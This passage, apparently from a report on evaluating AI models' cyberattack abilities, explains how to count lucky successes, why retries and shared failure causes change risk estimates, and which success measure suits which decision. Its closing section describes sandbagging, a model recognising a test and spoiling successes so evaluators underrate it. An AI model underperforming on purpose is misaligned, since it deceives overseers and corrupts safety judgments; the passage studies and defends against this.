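An attacker would not care that the successful attempt was lucky.

These two arguments are compatible if the correction for luck leaves the average unchanged. Suppose the agent passes stage 4 only when a certain service is available, which happens 20 percent of the time. Correcting for this event still gives an overall success rate of 5 percent, but with less noise, and the evaluator can use that rate to calculate the effect of retries. Discarding the successful runs as lucky would be a mistake, because it would give a success rate of zero even though an attacker could wait for the service.

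Yu and colleagues did not count evidence if an agent had guessed it. Excluding guesses makes sense for measuring skill, and also for measuring danger if the guess only satisfied the grader. But if a guess gives an agent access to a system, an attacker benefits as much as if the agent had gained that access by skill.

#### When attempts are not independent

Retries help less when attempts fail for the same reason. The next table shows four ways an average success rate of 2 percent could arise.

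| Source of the 2 percent | At least one success in 100 attempts on one target |
|---|---|
| Every attempt on every target has a 2% chance | 87% |
| One target in ten has a 20% chance, the others none | 10% |
| One target in 50 always falls, the others never | 2% |
| Every attempt has a 2% chance, but each failure has a 10% chance of ending the attack | 17% |

The last row describes an attacker whom defenders may notice and shut out. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. A success rate measured there may therefore be too high for a well-defended network, and it doesn't measure how many retries an attacker would get.

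Shared causes of failure offer much less protection if the attacker doesn't care which target they succeed against. An attacker who tries 100 randomly chosen targets once each also has an 87 percent chance of at least one success in the middle two rows, because they will probably come across a vulnerable target.

Multiplying the stages' success rates can understate the danger of a single attempt, because the stages may depend on each other. If the same hidden cause helps at every stage, the average rates in the five-stage example are compatible with an overall success rate as high as 20 percent, the rate of the weakest stage. Treating attempts as independent can cause the opposite error, overstating the danger of many attempts.

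To measure both effects, an evaluator needs several runs on each of many targets and a separate success rate for each target. Calculating the effect of 100 retries for each target and then averaging gives the right answer, whereas averaging the success rates first gives 87 percent in each of the top three rows.

| Decision | Suitable quantity |
|---|---|
| Is one model more capable than another? | Average success rate, corrected for known chance events |
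| Could an attacker succeed with only one try? | Success rate of a single full run |
| Could an attacker succeed by retrying? | Chance of at least one success in a stated number of tries, calculated per target |
| Could a small improvement make the model dangerous? | Overall success rate with the weakest stage improved |
| Can the developer rule out the ability? | Upper confidence limit, with stated assumptions about retries and saved progress |

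### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognizes a test may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Attribution then measures only the ability the model shows. If a model could pass stage 4 in 60 percent of attempts but spoils two thirds of those successes, its measured pass rate would be 20 percent, and the evaluator would wrongly report stage 4 as a weakness. The model could also sandbag again in reruns from a saved state.

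Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Among other limitations, it notes that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, and that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises evaluators to test for sandbagging and to allow testers to add tools or train the model further. If a little extra training raises the model's stage 4 score from 0.2 to 0.6, the model may have learned something new or been sandbagging before. A developer deciding whether to publish the model's weights can use the 0.6 score in either case, because anyone who downloads the model could do the same training.
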